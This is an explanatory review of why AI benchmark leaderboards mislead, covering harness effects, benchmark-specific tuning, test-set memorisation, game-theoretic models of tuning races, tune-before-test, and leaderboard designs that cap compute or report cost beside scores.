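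Testing every model in the same harness shows only how they rank in that harness. The harness favours models that suit it, including any trained with similar tools. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Even a simple harness affects models' scores. When Liu and Han switched off a Qwen model's reasoning, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode.

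Arjmandi used 80 private coding tasks to test whether models do worse with a neutral harness than with their own company's agent software, which is built around them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% with Anthropic's software and 50.0% with the neutral harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% with OpenAI's software and 54.4% with the neutral harness. The test was too small to rule out a difference of several points. The Claude result also averages two opposite patterns, since Anthropic's software was 9 points behind the neutral harness on tasks from real code repositories and 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed that split only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

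A shared harness can also change over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

Ranking the best system each developer can build measures what a customer could get. It also rewards good engineering, which a common harness leaves out. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the leaderboard's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This design favours developers with large engineering teams, those willing to spend more on each task, and whoever ran the latest test.

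The tables that companies publish with new models can mix scores from different test set-ups. In September 2026, four companies announced models with DeepSWE scores of 67.4%, 73.7%, 74.1% and 75.4%. Marie (2026) found in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that a new model often had a fresh evaluation with the newest harness, while its rivals' scores came from public leaderboards or their own makers' announcements. On AutomationBench, another benchmark, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its model Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Such a large gap almost certainly reflects a different test set-up.

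Customers always use a model and a harness together, which is one objection to separating the two. Zhang and colleagues accept this objection for customers, but argue that readers who treat a score as a ranking of models need to know which harness produced it.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them in detail. They calculated the reliability of each ranking, which is the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore rank the submitted systems reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is best.

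More tasks barely help with the second problem. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V_model / (V_model + V_pairing / h)

where V_model is the variance from lasting differences between models, V_pairing is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better, and h is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, a leaderboard with one harness can never exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has, but one with four harnesses can reach 0.8. On the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. The nine benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the individual estimates are rough.

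## Why do leaderboards reward tuning, and would tuning every model first help?

Developers spend resources on custom harnesses, private variants and long hyperparameter searches because a small gain in score can raise their rank. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game between competing developers. They conclude that an organiser could reduce this competition with tune-before-test, in which it fine-tunes every model on the same task data before scoring it.

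### What a higher place is worth

A high leaderboard rank can bring a developer more users, more attention and a better reputation. Readers often treat it as a measure of the model's overall quality. In September 2026, Marie noted that someone looking only at published scores might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blog post that cited one model's 67% on SWE-bench, against 54.6% for GPT-4.1, as evidence that Chinese models were "winning".

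The value of moving up one place depends on how quickly rewards fall with rank. If customers notice only the leader, moving from second to first is worth a lot, but moving from ninth to eighth is worth nothing. If buyers test the top five models, the valuable move is from sixth to fifth. When scores are as close as they are near the top of SWE-bench Verified, a little tuning can be enough to make that move.

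### Practising the task or seeing the questions

Developers of large language models mostly choose their own training data, and Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of using that freedom. Training on the test task uses material like the benchmark's, such as new questions in the same format or feedback that follows the same scoring rules, while training on the test set uses the benchmark's own questions.

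*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a large-scale example of the first kind. The researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and, by default, kept the top 10% of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Benchmark rules often don't forbid this, and outsiders can hardly detect it. It may teach skills that carry over to other tasks, in which case it isn't benchmark-specific tuning.

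Shibaev and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to other tasks. About 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The researchers made three new kinds of task from Django's code: writing a function from its description, finishing a half-written function and repairing a broken one. They tested seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned on records of agents fixing reported bugs. The fine-tuned models showed little or no gain over the originals on the new tasks or on a separate set of programming puzzles.

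The models had no tools and one attempt per task, so the test would miss any skill that appears only inside an agent harness. They were also fairly small, at most 32 billion parameters. Shibaev and colleagues accept that the leading companies' models have improved on many benchmarks at once, which is better evidence of general progress, and that a large, consistent gap between two models usually reflects a real difference.

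Two other papers report similar findings. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, varied the training data while keeping the training settings fixed. Data that resembled a benchmark raised narrow scores but limited broader improvement, while models trained on more varied data generalised better. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that benchmark-specific behaviour is common among the highest-scoring speech-recognition models on two public benchmarks. These models tended to reproduce the benchmark's transcript even when the audio contradicted it.

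### Signs of both kinds in late 2026

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for both kinds of training. To test for practice on the task, they used MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 DeepSWE tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames. On the modified tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which shrank Kimi's lead from 8.0 points to 5.5. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder.

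They also found more direct evidence of training on the test itself. They gave base models, which have been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions, one benchmark question and let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over many runs it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems together with the official solutions, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. One of the reproduced problems contained a typo from the original.

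Qin and colleagues then recalculated the average score on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE's drop from first to last doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four, because it might have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them. Its adjusted score implies that it got about 97% of the unrecited OpenBookQA questions right, against 98.6% on the whole test. It may be good at these questions, or it may have memorised more of them than it recited. Either way, its original lead is not good evidence that it is the best of the four.

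Agents can also reveal knowledge of a hidden test. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't mention vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the counts are less certain than the verbatim matches.

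A new version of a benchmark can also reorder models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first, though its score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. SWE-2 fell from third (50.0%) to last (23.9%). SWE-2 may have been tuned to the old version, but the new version also has stricter grading and larger tasks. Its official solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, so SWE-2 may just be worse at large tasks.

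### Benchmarking as a game

In the game that Chen and colleagues describe, the organiser moves first by choosing how to evaluate models. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much benchmark-specific effort to add. Each model i has a latent quality θᵢ, meaning its general ability before this effort. The developers know every model's quality, but the organiser doesn't. Effort eᵢ can be measured in training steps, and the model's score v(θᵢ, eᵢ) depends on both quality and effort. The model in place j earns its developer a reward Rⱼ, which never increases further down the table. A developer's payoff is the reward minus the cost of the effort:

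Uᵢ = R_rank(i) − c(eᵢ)

Zero effort costs nothing, and the cost is convex, which means that each additional step costs at least as much as the one before. Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about scores:

- With equal effort, a better model scores higher.
- Effort raises a score with diminishing returns, until the score approaches a ceiling.
- The extra effort that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

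An outcome is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium, the models are ranked by quality, apart from ties, and no developer makes any extra effort. The developer in last place makes none because its reward would be the same however much it made. The developer one place above has a better model and beats the last one without extra effort, so it makes none either, and the same reasoning applies to each place up to the top.

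Zero effort is stable only if no developer would profit from overtaking the model just above it. If e*ᵣ is the smallest effort that would take the model in place r past its neighbour, the condition is

c(e*ᵣ) ≥ Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ for every place r from 2 down

The condition only needs to be checked between neighbouring places because, under the assumptions about costs and scores, jumping several places costs at least as much as the one-place moves combined. If the condition fails at any place, the game has no stable outcome.

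### Why the race need not settle

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 60, and each training step costs 1. Without tuning, model A is better than model B, but 18 steps would put B ahead, so B's developer spends 18 to gain 40. A's developer then adds a few steps to retake the lead, and the two keep responding to each other until overtaking would cost B's developer more than 40 in total. B's developer is then better off stopping and accepting second place. A's developer no longer needs its extra steps, so it cuts back to zero, and B can overtake again for 18.

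If second place were worth 95, B's developer would not spend 18 to gain 5, and neither developer would tune. Large jumps between adjacent rewards therefore cause the race. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies this, although they write at one point that flat rewards cause it. Close scores also encourage the race, because overtaking then takes less tuning. Chen and colleagues expect this on benchmarks where all the leading models do very well and on new ones where they all do badly.

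### How well the game fits real leaderboards

Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, but their theorem proves less than that. It rules out only equilibria in which each developer settles on one fixed amount of effort, so there may still be one in which developers vary their effort unpredictably. The theorem also applies only where the reward for overtaking a competitor outweighs the effort, and the paper does not measure what a rank is worth on any real leaderboard.

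The game also treats scores as exact. Chen and colleagues say that readers can treat them as expected scores, but a leaderboard ranks actual scores, which depend partly on luck. When scores are noisy, a little more effort slightly improves a developer's chance of moving up but doesn't guarantee it. This removes the sudden jump in reward that the proof depends on. Developers might then all settle on a steady amount of tuning, which would be stable but wasteful.

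Real developers don't know the quality of their rivals' unreleased models, so they must guess how much tuning is enough and may tune more than necessary to be safe. They also submit repeatedly instead of all acting at the same time. Chen and colleagues mention noise, uncertainty about competitors and more flexible budgets as subjects for later work.

They did check the assumptions about scores, by fine-tuning five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks, with size as a stand-in for quality. The assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most likely ending to a passage, a smaller model could not catch up with a larger one, so its developer would have no reason to tune. Models from one family are a favourable test of these assumptions because, unlike models from competing companies, they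 probably had similar preparation before the experiment.

### What happens when the organiser tunes every model

Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, summarises his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He and his colleagues propose tune-before-test as one repair. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, where they call it train-before-test.

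For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a copy of every model on the same set of up to 50,000 training examples, with the same settings and five passes through the data. They kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set and scored it on the test set. This took 1,464 fine-tuning runs, one for each pairing of model and benchmark. Giving every model the same training is meant to remove most of the advantage a developer gets from having already tuned its model for the benchmark.

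They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely different benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order the same way, minus the share they order differently. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Average agreement (Kendall's tau) | Models as released | After tune-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Between all pairs of the 24 benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
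| Between MRPC and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Between mathematics benchmarks | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Between text prediction and the benchmarks | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Ignoring ties, the rise from 0.51 to 0.74 means that two benchmarks order about 87% of model pairs the same way, up from about 75%. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The last row uses perplexity on text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv. The results suggest that some of the disagreement between leaderboards comes from unequal preparation.

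Agreement doesn't prove that the shared ranking is correct. After tuning, one common factor explained 85% of the variation in scores, up from 69%, and models pretrained with more compute tended to score higher on that factor. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it is general ability, scale or something else. They also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, so the results describe benchmarks where the method works.

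### From 18 steps to 384,668

Chen and colleagues use Winogrande to estimate how tune-before-test changes the amount of extra training a model needs to move up a rank. Each Winogrande question asks which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence. Without shared tuning, some Qwen2.5 model could overtake the next larger one with only 18 extra training steps of eight examples each, or 144 examples. After the organiser has trained every model for 3,000 steps, even the easiest change of rank would take at least 384,668 more steps, or about three million examples.

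Diminishing returns explain the difference. The researchers fitted each model's results with the formula

logit(score) = α + β log(1 + e)

after rescaling the score to run from the model's floor to its ceiling. The logit stretches the scale near both ends, α sets the starting level, and β sets how fast the model gains from effort e. By this formula, each further gain needs several times as much training as the last. It also implies that the effort a weaker model needs to catch up grows roughly in proportion to (1 + Δ)^(1/γ), where Δ is the number of shared steps and γ is the weaker model's β divided by the stronger model's. If γ is one third, ten times as much shared training makes catching up about 1,000 times as expensive.

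The larger figure is an extrapolation. The researchers trained the models for at most 3,000 steps, and 384,668 is about 128 times that, so a small error in the fitted curve could change it enormously. Both figures also come from models whose sizes differ a lot, and models of nearly equal quality would be easier to reorder. The experiment is good evidence that overtaking takes much more training after shared tuning, but it doesn't reliably show how much more.

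The calculation also assumes that the developer and the organiser use the same kind of training. A developer who prepares in some other way, such as generating millions of practice problems or training with rewards for correct answers, might keep an advantage even after 3,000 ordinary steps. Shared tuning also doesn't remove the advantage of memorised answers. Fine-tuning ERNIE's rivals on OpenBookQA's training questions would not give them the test answers that ERNIE has memorised.

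### Cost, missing data and closed models

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, and the total grows with every model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and tuning much larger ones would take far more. Chen and colleagues think a small amount of tuning can be enough. In an example where gaining a place is worth 1,000 training steps, they estimate that tuning every model for about four steps first would deter developers from tuning their own models to overtake others. But they chose that reward for illustration, and the estimate relies on the same fitted curves and leaves out a constant factor.

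A benchmark also needs training examples, which many lack. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks supply them. The choice of examples matters too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a standard test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

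Their alternative needs one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, with a reward for getting it right. It then works through the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, writing several solutions to each and receiving a reward for those that match its most common answer. Accuracy varied by less than one point when they changed the starting question. They also trained models on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the two halves gave almost the same results.

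Wang and Heckel applied this to a base mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After the extra practice, the lead almost disappeared. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported progress came from familiarity with the task. But their method also gives models practice in reasoning, so the base model may have learned real reasoning skills that the others had learned earlier.

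The same doubt applies to tune-before-test in general. The method measures how well a model does after brief training, so its scores mix what the model can already do with how quickly it adapts. Chen and colleagues accept this. Zhang and colleagues reply that companies usually adapt a model to their own needs, which makes its untuned score less relevant to them. That argument is weaker for people who use a chatbot as released.

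The organiser's training settings can also affect the rankings. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same hyperparameters, but in Han's comparison of two network designs, the ranking reversed when each design got its own learning rate. Tuning each model separately brings back the need for a tuning budget, but the organiser can make that budget equal for all models and publish it.

Closed models are the hardest practical problem, because some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their models. An organiser would have to leave those models out or rank them untuned beside tuned ones, which would be unfair in a new way. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and hope the protocol would encourage them to allow fine-tuning. A company whose model already leads the ordinary leaderboards has little reason to do so.

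## Which leaderboard designs control for compute or tuning effort?

Tune-before-test equalises tuning by having the organiser do it, which is expensive and excludes most closed models. Other organisers have limited the number of trials, capped compute, restricted the size of the finished system, published the system's cost beside its score, or relied on developers to report how much they tuned. Several of these designs control something other than the tuning budget.

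Running cost is what a user pays each time the finished system runs. Search effort is what the developer spent to find that system, roughly the number of trials multiplied by the compute each one used. If a developer scores 500 prompts on 200 questions each, at one cent per answer, and submits the best prompt, the search costs $1,000. The submitted system still costs only a cent per answer, so a leaderboard with a cost column would list it as far cheaper than an untuned rival that costs a dollar per answer.

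### AlgoPerf: five trials or none

AlgoPerf ranks training algorithms, the procedures that update a network's parameters, by how quickly they train a fixed set of networks to a target score. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs it. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Every submission had to train the same eight networks, including speech recognisers and image classifiers, on the same kind of machine.

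Under the external-tuning rules, submitters declare a range for each hyperparameter and must use the same ranges for every network. The organisers draw five configurations from those ranges, train with all five and record the time of the one that reaches the target first. They do this five times with different random seeds and take the median.

Under the self-tuning rules, the organisers make one run per seed, and submitters may not leave any hyperparameter open. The algorithm can still try out settings during the run, but the time this takes counts towards the measured training time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which set out the original rules, states that "any tuning should save more time than it costs". According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, external tuning simulates a team that can try several settings in parallel, while self-tuning simulates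 a team with a single machine.

The external-tuning winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained the networks about 28% faster on average than a baseline. The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, beat its own baseline by about 8%. Kasimbeg and colleagues calculated that Schedule-Free AdamW would have ranked eighth among the externally tuned entries, using one trial per seed while the others used five.

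The limit of five covers only the trials the organisers run. Submitters can run as many as they like beforehand, and instead of ranges they may submit five configurations they already know to be good. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. Using an updated AlgoPerf with nine networks, it scores 13 self-tuning submissions from 0 to 1, where 1 means fastest on every network. One submission of the Muon algorithm scored 0.423. With the hyperparameters from another team's Muon submission and no change to its code, it would have scored 0.314. Its more efficient code added only 0.017 to 0.040 to its score.

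Another algorithm, AdEMAMix, ranks both second and twelfth on the same leaderboard. It adds a slow-moving memory of past training steps to AdamW, a standard algorithm. The second-place entry was set to phase in this memory over 500,000 steps, but no network trained for more than about 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A reader who saw only the name would credit AdEMAMix with a result that came from the settings.

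The choice of five trials also affects the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms and estimated the expected best score for every budget. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo did best, because only 1% of its configurations failed badly, compared with 70% or more for the other three. With larger budgets, Muon and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, overtook it.

AlgoPerf partly guards against unlimited preparation by requiring one set of ranges or settings for every network. Users can also use whatever a submitter finds by searching beforehand, as long as it works on networks outside the benchmark. In the first competition, the organisers checked whether submissions worked beyond the benchmark's own networks by testing them on altered versions of six of the eight. Ignoring these variants would have made only two entries swap places, and the organisers recommended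 dropping the variants to save money and labour. Without them, a submitter can tune on exactly the networks that decide the score.

Controlling for tuning effort takes a lot of compute. Scoring the first competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics cards each, or more than five and a half years on one machine. An externally tuned submission took almost twice as long to score as a self-tuning one, although self-tuning runs had three times the time limit.

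### MLPerf: shared settings

MLPerf Training, another MLCommons benchmark, ranks computer systems by how fast they train a given model. The organisers want to compare chips and software, so they don't want clever hyperparameter choices to affect the ranking. But they can't simply fix every setting, because systems differ too much. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that a fair test with the same code "and even hyperparameters is difficult".

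MLCommons has a "closed" division that permits only a short list of changes. In slides from 2021, David Kanter of MLCommons says submitters may vary batch size, number format and padding, for example. They may not change the number of layers or the random order of the data, and their model must be mathematically equivalent to a reference version. An "open" division accepts other models.

Even a short list of tunable hyperparameters leaves room for a long search. The speaker in a 2019 talk, recorded in AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, said that finding good hyperparameters was expensive and would turn the benchmark into a search contest. MLPerf therefore lets submitters borrow hyperparameters from each other's entries. Mattson (2020), one of the organisers, reported that settings carry over surprisingly well between systems of similar size. Borrowing doesn't limit how much anyone searches,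 but it removes most of the advantage of searching more than a rival.

A second rule limits what a search can gain. Dell Technologies, which enters the benchmark, describes a program that checks submissions against a reference to catch any that need less training. The organisers also require repeated runs, from three for a large language model to 40 for a medical-imaging model, because training times vary by chance.

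MLPerf is still running, and its approach works well for its purpose, but it would be hard to copy on a leaderboard that compares different models. Borrowing hyperparameters works in MLPerf because everyone trains the same model. In Han's comparison of two network designs, settings that suited one put the other at a disadvantage.

### A cap on the training run

The LLM Efficiency Challenge at NeurIPS 2023 limited the compute for one training run, giving contestants 24 hours on a single graphics card to fine-tune an approved open model. Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025) report in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* that 182 teams registered and submitted 225 entries across two tracks, one for each of two kinds of card. Entrants knew the first-round tasks in advance. The second round, which counted for two thirds of the final score, used tasks kept hidden until submissions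 closed.

The organisers reran the finalists' training code. The top ten solutions on each track all finished within the limit, most of them in 15 to 20 hours. At the organisers' rental prices, that much time cost about $7 on the cheaper card and $20 on the other.

Those figures cover only the final run. The contest lasted 92 days, so a team with ten cards could have tried 920 full-length runs, for about $22,000 at the organisers' price of $1 an hour, and still have entered a model that cost $24 to train. Each team had only three entries per track, according to *Birbal* (2024), a winning team's account. But that team tested many mixtures of training data on the published tasks before choosing one, and an automatic service that scored trial entries completed more than 700 evaluations.

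The hidden tasks did more than the 24-hour cap to limit the benefit of that search. Scores on the open and hidden tasks correlated at 0.18 on one track and −0.08 on the other. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) describes a finalist that came 7th of 33 in the open round and 11th of 17 in the hidden one. Saroufim and colleagues conclude that either the entries had overfitted to the open tasks or the two sets tested different skills. The correlations may also be low because weak entries never reached the hidden round, and correlations are usually lower among entries of similar quality.

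The organisers did not repeat that contest in the same form, and turned to a coding contest in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest similar to the earlier one, called Parameter Golf. Entrants trained a small language model for at most ten minutes on eight graphics cards, and the model and its code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks. OpenAI reran every entry on the record leaderboard.

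Most entrants used AI coding agents, so each trial took little human effort. Many submissions were small changes to an existing leader, so the search behind a record included the work done on the earlier entries it built on. According to OpenAI, the cloud-computing company Runpod sponsored the contest with $1,000,000 of compute. If a graphics card of that type rents for $3 an hour, one permitted run costs $4, and the sponsorship would pay for 250,000 runs.

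### Charging for every experiment

A cap on each run controls the compute per trial but not the number of trials. To control both, the organiser also has to count the trials, which is easiest when the whole search happens on the organiser's system. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI research agents that try to improve a small language model. Each agent starts from the same program and pursues one of nine targets, such as fewer parameters or faster answers, while keeping the model's prediction error below a set limit.

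Each search gets 100 experiments of up to ten minutes' training, or at most about 17 hours on one graphics card. The organisers count an experiment towards the limit as soon as it starts on the card, even if it crashes or the agent abandons it. They record every experiment and score the best one that meets the requirements, even if the agent preferred a different program.

A simple method that tries one change at a time and keeps it if it helps came second overall with both language models tested, ahead of several more elaborate systems. Although the systems had equal limits, they didn't run equal numbers of experiments. With GPT-6 Astra, one averaged only 15 per search and another averaged 30.

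The count leaves out the work that went into designing each research system beforehand. Each experiment also uses a single random seed, so a program whose error is typically just above the limit can fall below it by chance. Still, this is the only recent example here in which the organisers know exactly how many trials produced a score.

*RSI Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents train other models, takes a looser approach. The organisers publish each agent's spending on AI services and its GPU hours but don't require the totals to be equal. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU hours, and its model got a higher human rating than those trained by Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which each used roughly 1,000. Under Dodge and colleagues' rule about unequal budgets, this result is easy to interpret because the agent with the smaller budget won.

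### One team tunes everything

An organiser can also run all the searches. *Personalized Benchmarking with the Ludwig Benchmarking Toolkit* (Narayan, Molino and colleagues, 2021) presents software for this. The user lists the models and datasets, then decides what stays the same for every model, such as the data split, training time, hyperparameter ranges or tuning budget. The toolkit runs the searches and saves a file for each experiment, which anyone can use to repeat it with one command.

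One study compared seven models on nine text-classification datasets, using a toolkit that measures speed and cost as well as accuracy. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, had the best balance of accuracy and speed. Because of what it measures, the toolkit can cover running cost and search effort in the same study.

The fairness of such a comparison depends on the ranges the user picks. In one of their examples, a recurrent network and ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, share a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, and the search varies only the batch size. The two searches are identical, but the learning rate may suit one model better. A single team also has to do all the computing. Seven models on nine datasets require 63 searches, so 20 trials each would mean 1,260 training runs. The toolkit has no standing leaderboard, and a developer who wants a high public rank has no reason to use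 it.

### Limits on the finished system

EfficientQA, a contest at NeurIPS in 2020, limited storage. Entrants built systems that answered factual questions without access to the internet, and everything a system needed, including its model and any stored text, counted towards its size. One track had no size limit, one allowed 6 gigabytes and another 500 megabytes. In the fourth track, the smallest system that got at least 25% of the questions right won.

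The best systems scored about 54% with no limit, 53% in 6 gigabytes and 33% in 500 megabytes. The smallest system to pass 25% took up about 29 megabytes. The 6-gigabyte limit lowered the best score by only about one point, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not have shown. The contest took place only once, and none of its tracks limited how many versions a team could train. A storage limit can even require more search, because fitting a system into a small space takes many attempts.

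Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, propose budgets for search systems such as those on MS MARCO. They measured several systems on the same rented machines. The table gives results on their cheapest machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Accuracy is scored out of 100, based on how high the right passage appears in the first ten results.

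| System | Accuracy | Delay per query (milliseconds) | Cost per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | 10 | $0.48 |
| DPR | 31.7 | 146 | $6.78 |
| BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | 46 | $2.15 |
| ColBERTv2, small setting | 39.4 | 206 | $9.58 |
| ColBERTv2, medium setting | 39.7 | 321 | $14.90 |
| ColBERTv2, large setting | 39.7 | 459 | $21.30 |

Santhanam and colleagues suggest three ways to rank such systems, including by accuracy under a limit on cost or delay, and by cost among systems that meet a minimum accuracy. With a limit of $5 per million queries, BT-SPLADE-L is the most accurate, but at $10 the small setting of ColBERTv2 is. BT-SPLADE-L is also the cheapest system that reaches 38 points of accuracy, but it does not reach 39.

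The third way combines all the measures into one number. They recommend Dynascore for this, which Ma and colleagues developed in 2021 for Facebook's evaluation site Dynaboard. It converts each measure into accuracy points, using the rate at which the ranked models trade that measure for accuracy. If an extra point of accuracy comes with 20 milliseconds of delay on average, a model that answers 40 milliseconds sooner than its rival gets credit for two points. The organiser then chooses how heavily to weight that credit. Because the rate is calculated from the models in the table, a new entry can change the gap between two others.

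Hardware matters as much as the ranking rule. Two earlier papers had reported delays of 220 and 691 milliseconds for the same search system, so Santhanam and colleagues want every entry tied to a machine anyone can rent. The small setting of ColBERTv2 cost less per query on a machine that rents for 3.5 times as much ($8.19 per million queries), because it ran four times as fast there.

### Cost beside the score

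*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) explains in economic terms why a plain ranking serves users badly. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but on a leaderboard a gain counts only if it moves the model up a place. A ranking by accuracy also ignores the resources each prediction uses. Suppose a simple word-counting model gets 78%, an older neural network 81% and the leader, based on BERT, 92%. Many users would be glad of a small, fast model that gets 85%, but its developer would not gain first place.

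They don't think one formula can suit everyone, so they want leaderboards to require figures such as model size, latency and energy use, and to let visitors set their own weights. They say that asking researchers for these figures won't be enough, since developers gain nothing by volunteering them. Training time is the item on their list closest to tuning effort, but the published model's training time leaves out the versions the developer discarded.

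The cost of running agents became too large to ignore. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that evaluations must control for it, and plots accuracy against cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent is at least as accurate for less money. The paper also applies a stricter test that compares each agent with combinations of two others, because users can divide their tasks between agents. If one agent solves 60% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 80% at $5, sending half of the tasks to each solves 70% for an average of $3. An agent that solves 65% for $3 is then a poor choice, although neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

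*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public leaderboard that lists, for each pairing of model and harness, the accuracy and cost of the best run and whether the pairing is on the frontier. Using the best run brings back the winner's curse.

Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalysed 58,197 results from this leaderboard on seven benchmarks. Each step along the frontier leads to an agent that costs more and is expected to be more accurate, but in 27 of 35 steps the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. The published costs differed from a standard estimate based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7. The organiser can measure these running costs directly, so a discrepancy this large is a reason for caution about any column that depends on a developer's own records.

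ARC Prize, which publishes the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, also shows cost per task beside the score. In December 2024 it reported 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% when the same model used 172 times as much compute. Without the cost, the higher score would seem to come from a better model. On its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize runs and verifies results on two semi-private question sets. Developers report all other results themselves, and ARC Prize generally does not check them.

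The next table sets out what each design controls. "Before entry" means the tuning that developers do before the organiser sees the system.

| Design | Running cost | Search effort | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoPerf, external tuning | Training time is the score | Five trials per seed, no limit before entry | In the rules |
| AlgoPerf, self-tuning | Training time is the score | One run per seed, no limit before entry | New results in 2026 |
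| MLPerf, closed division | Training time is the score | Few open settings, borrowing allowed | In use |
| LLM Efficiency Challenge | Time limit for answering | 24 hours per run, any number of runs | Ended in 2023 |
| Parameter Golf | 16-megabyte limit | 10 minutes per run, any number of runs | Ended in 2026 |
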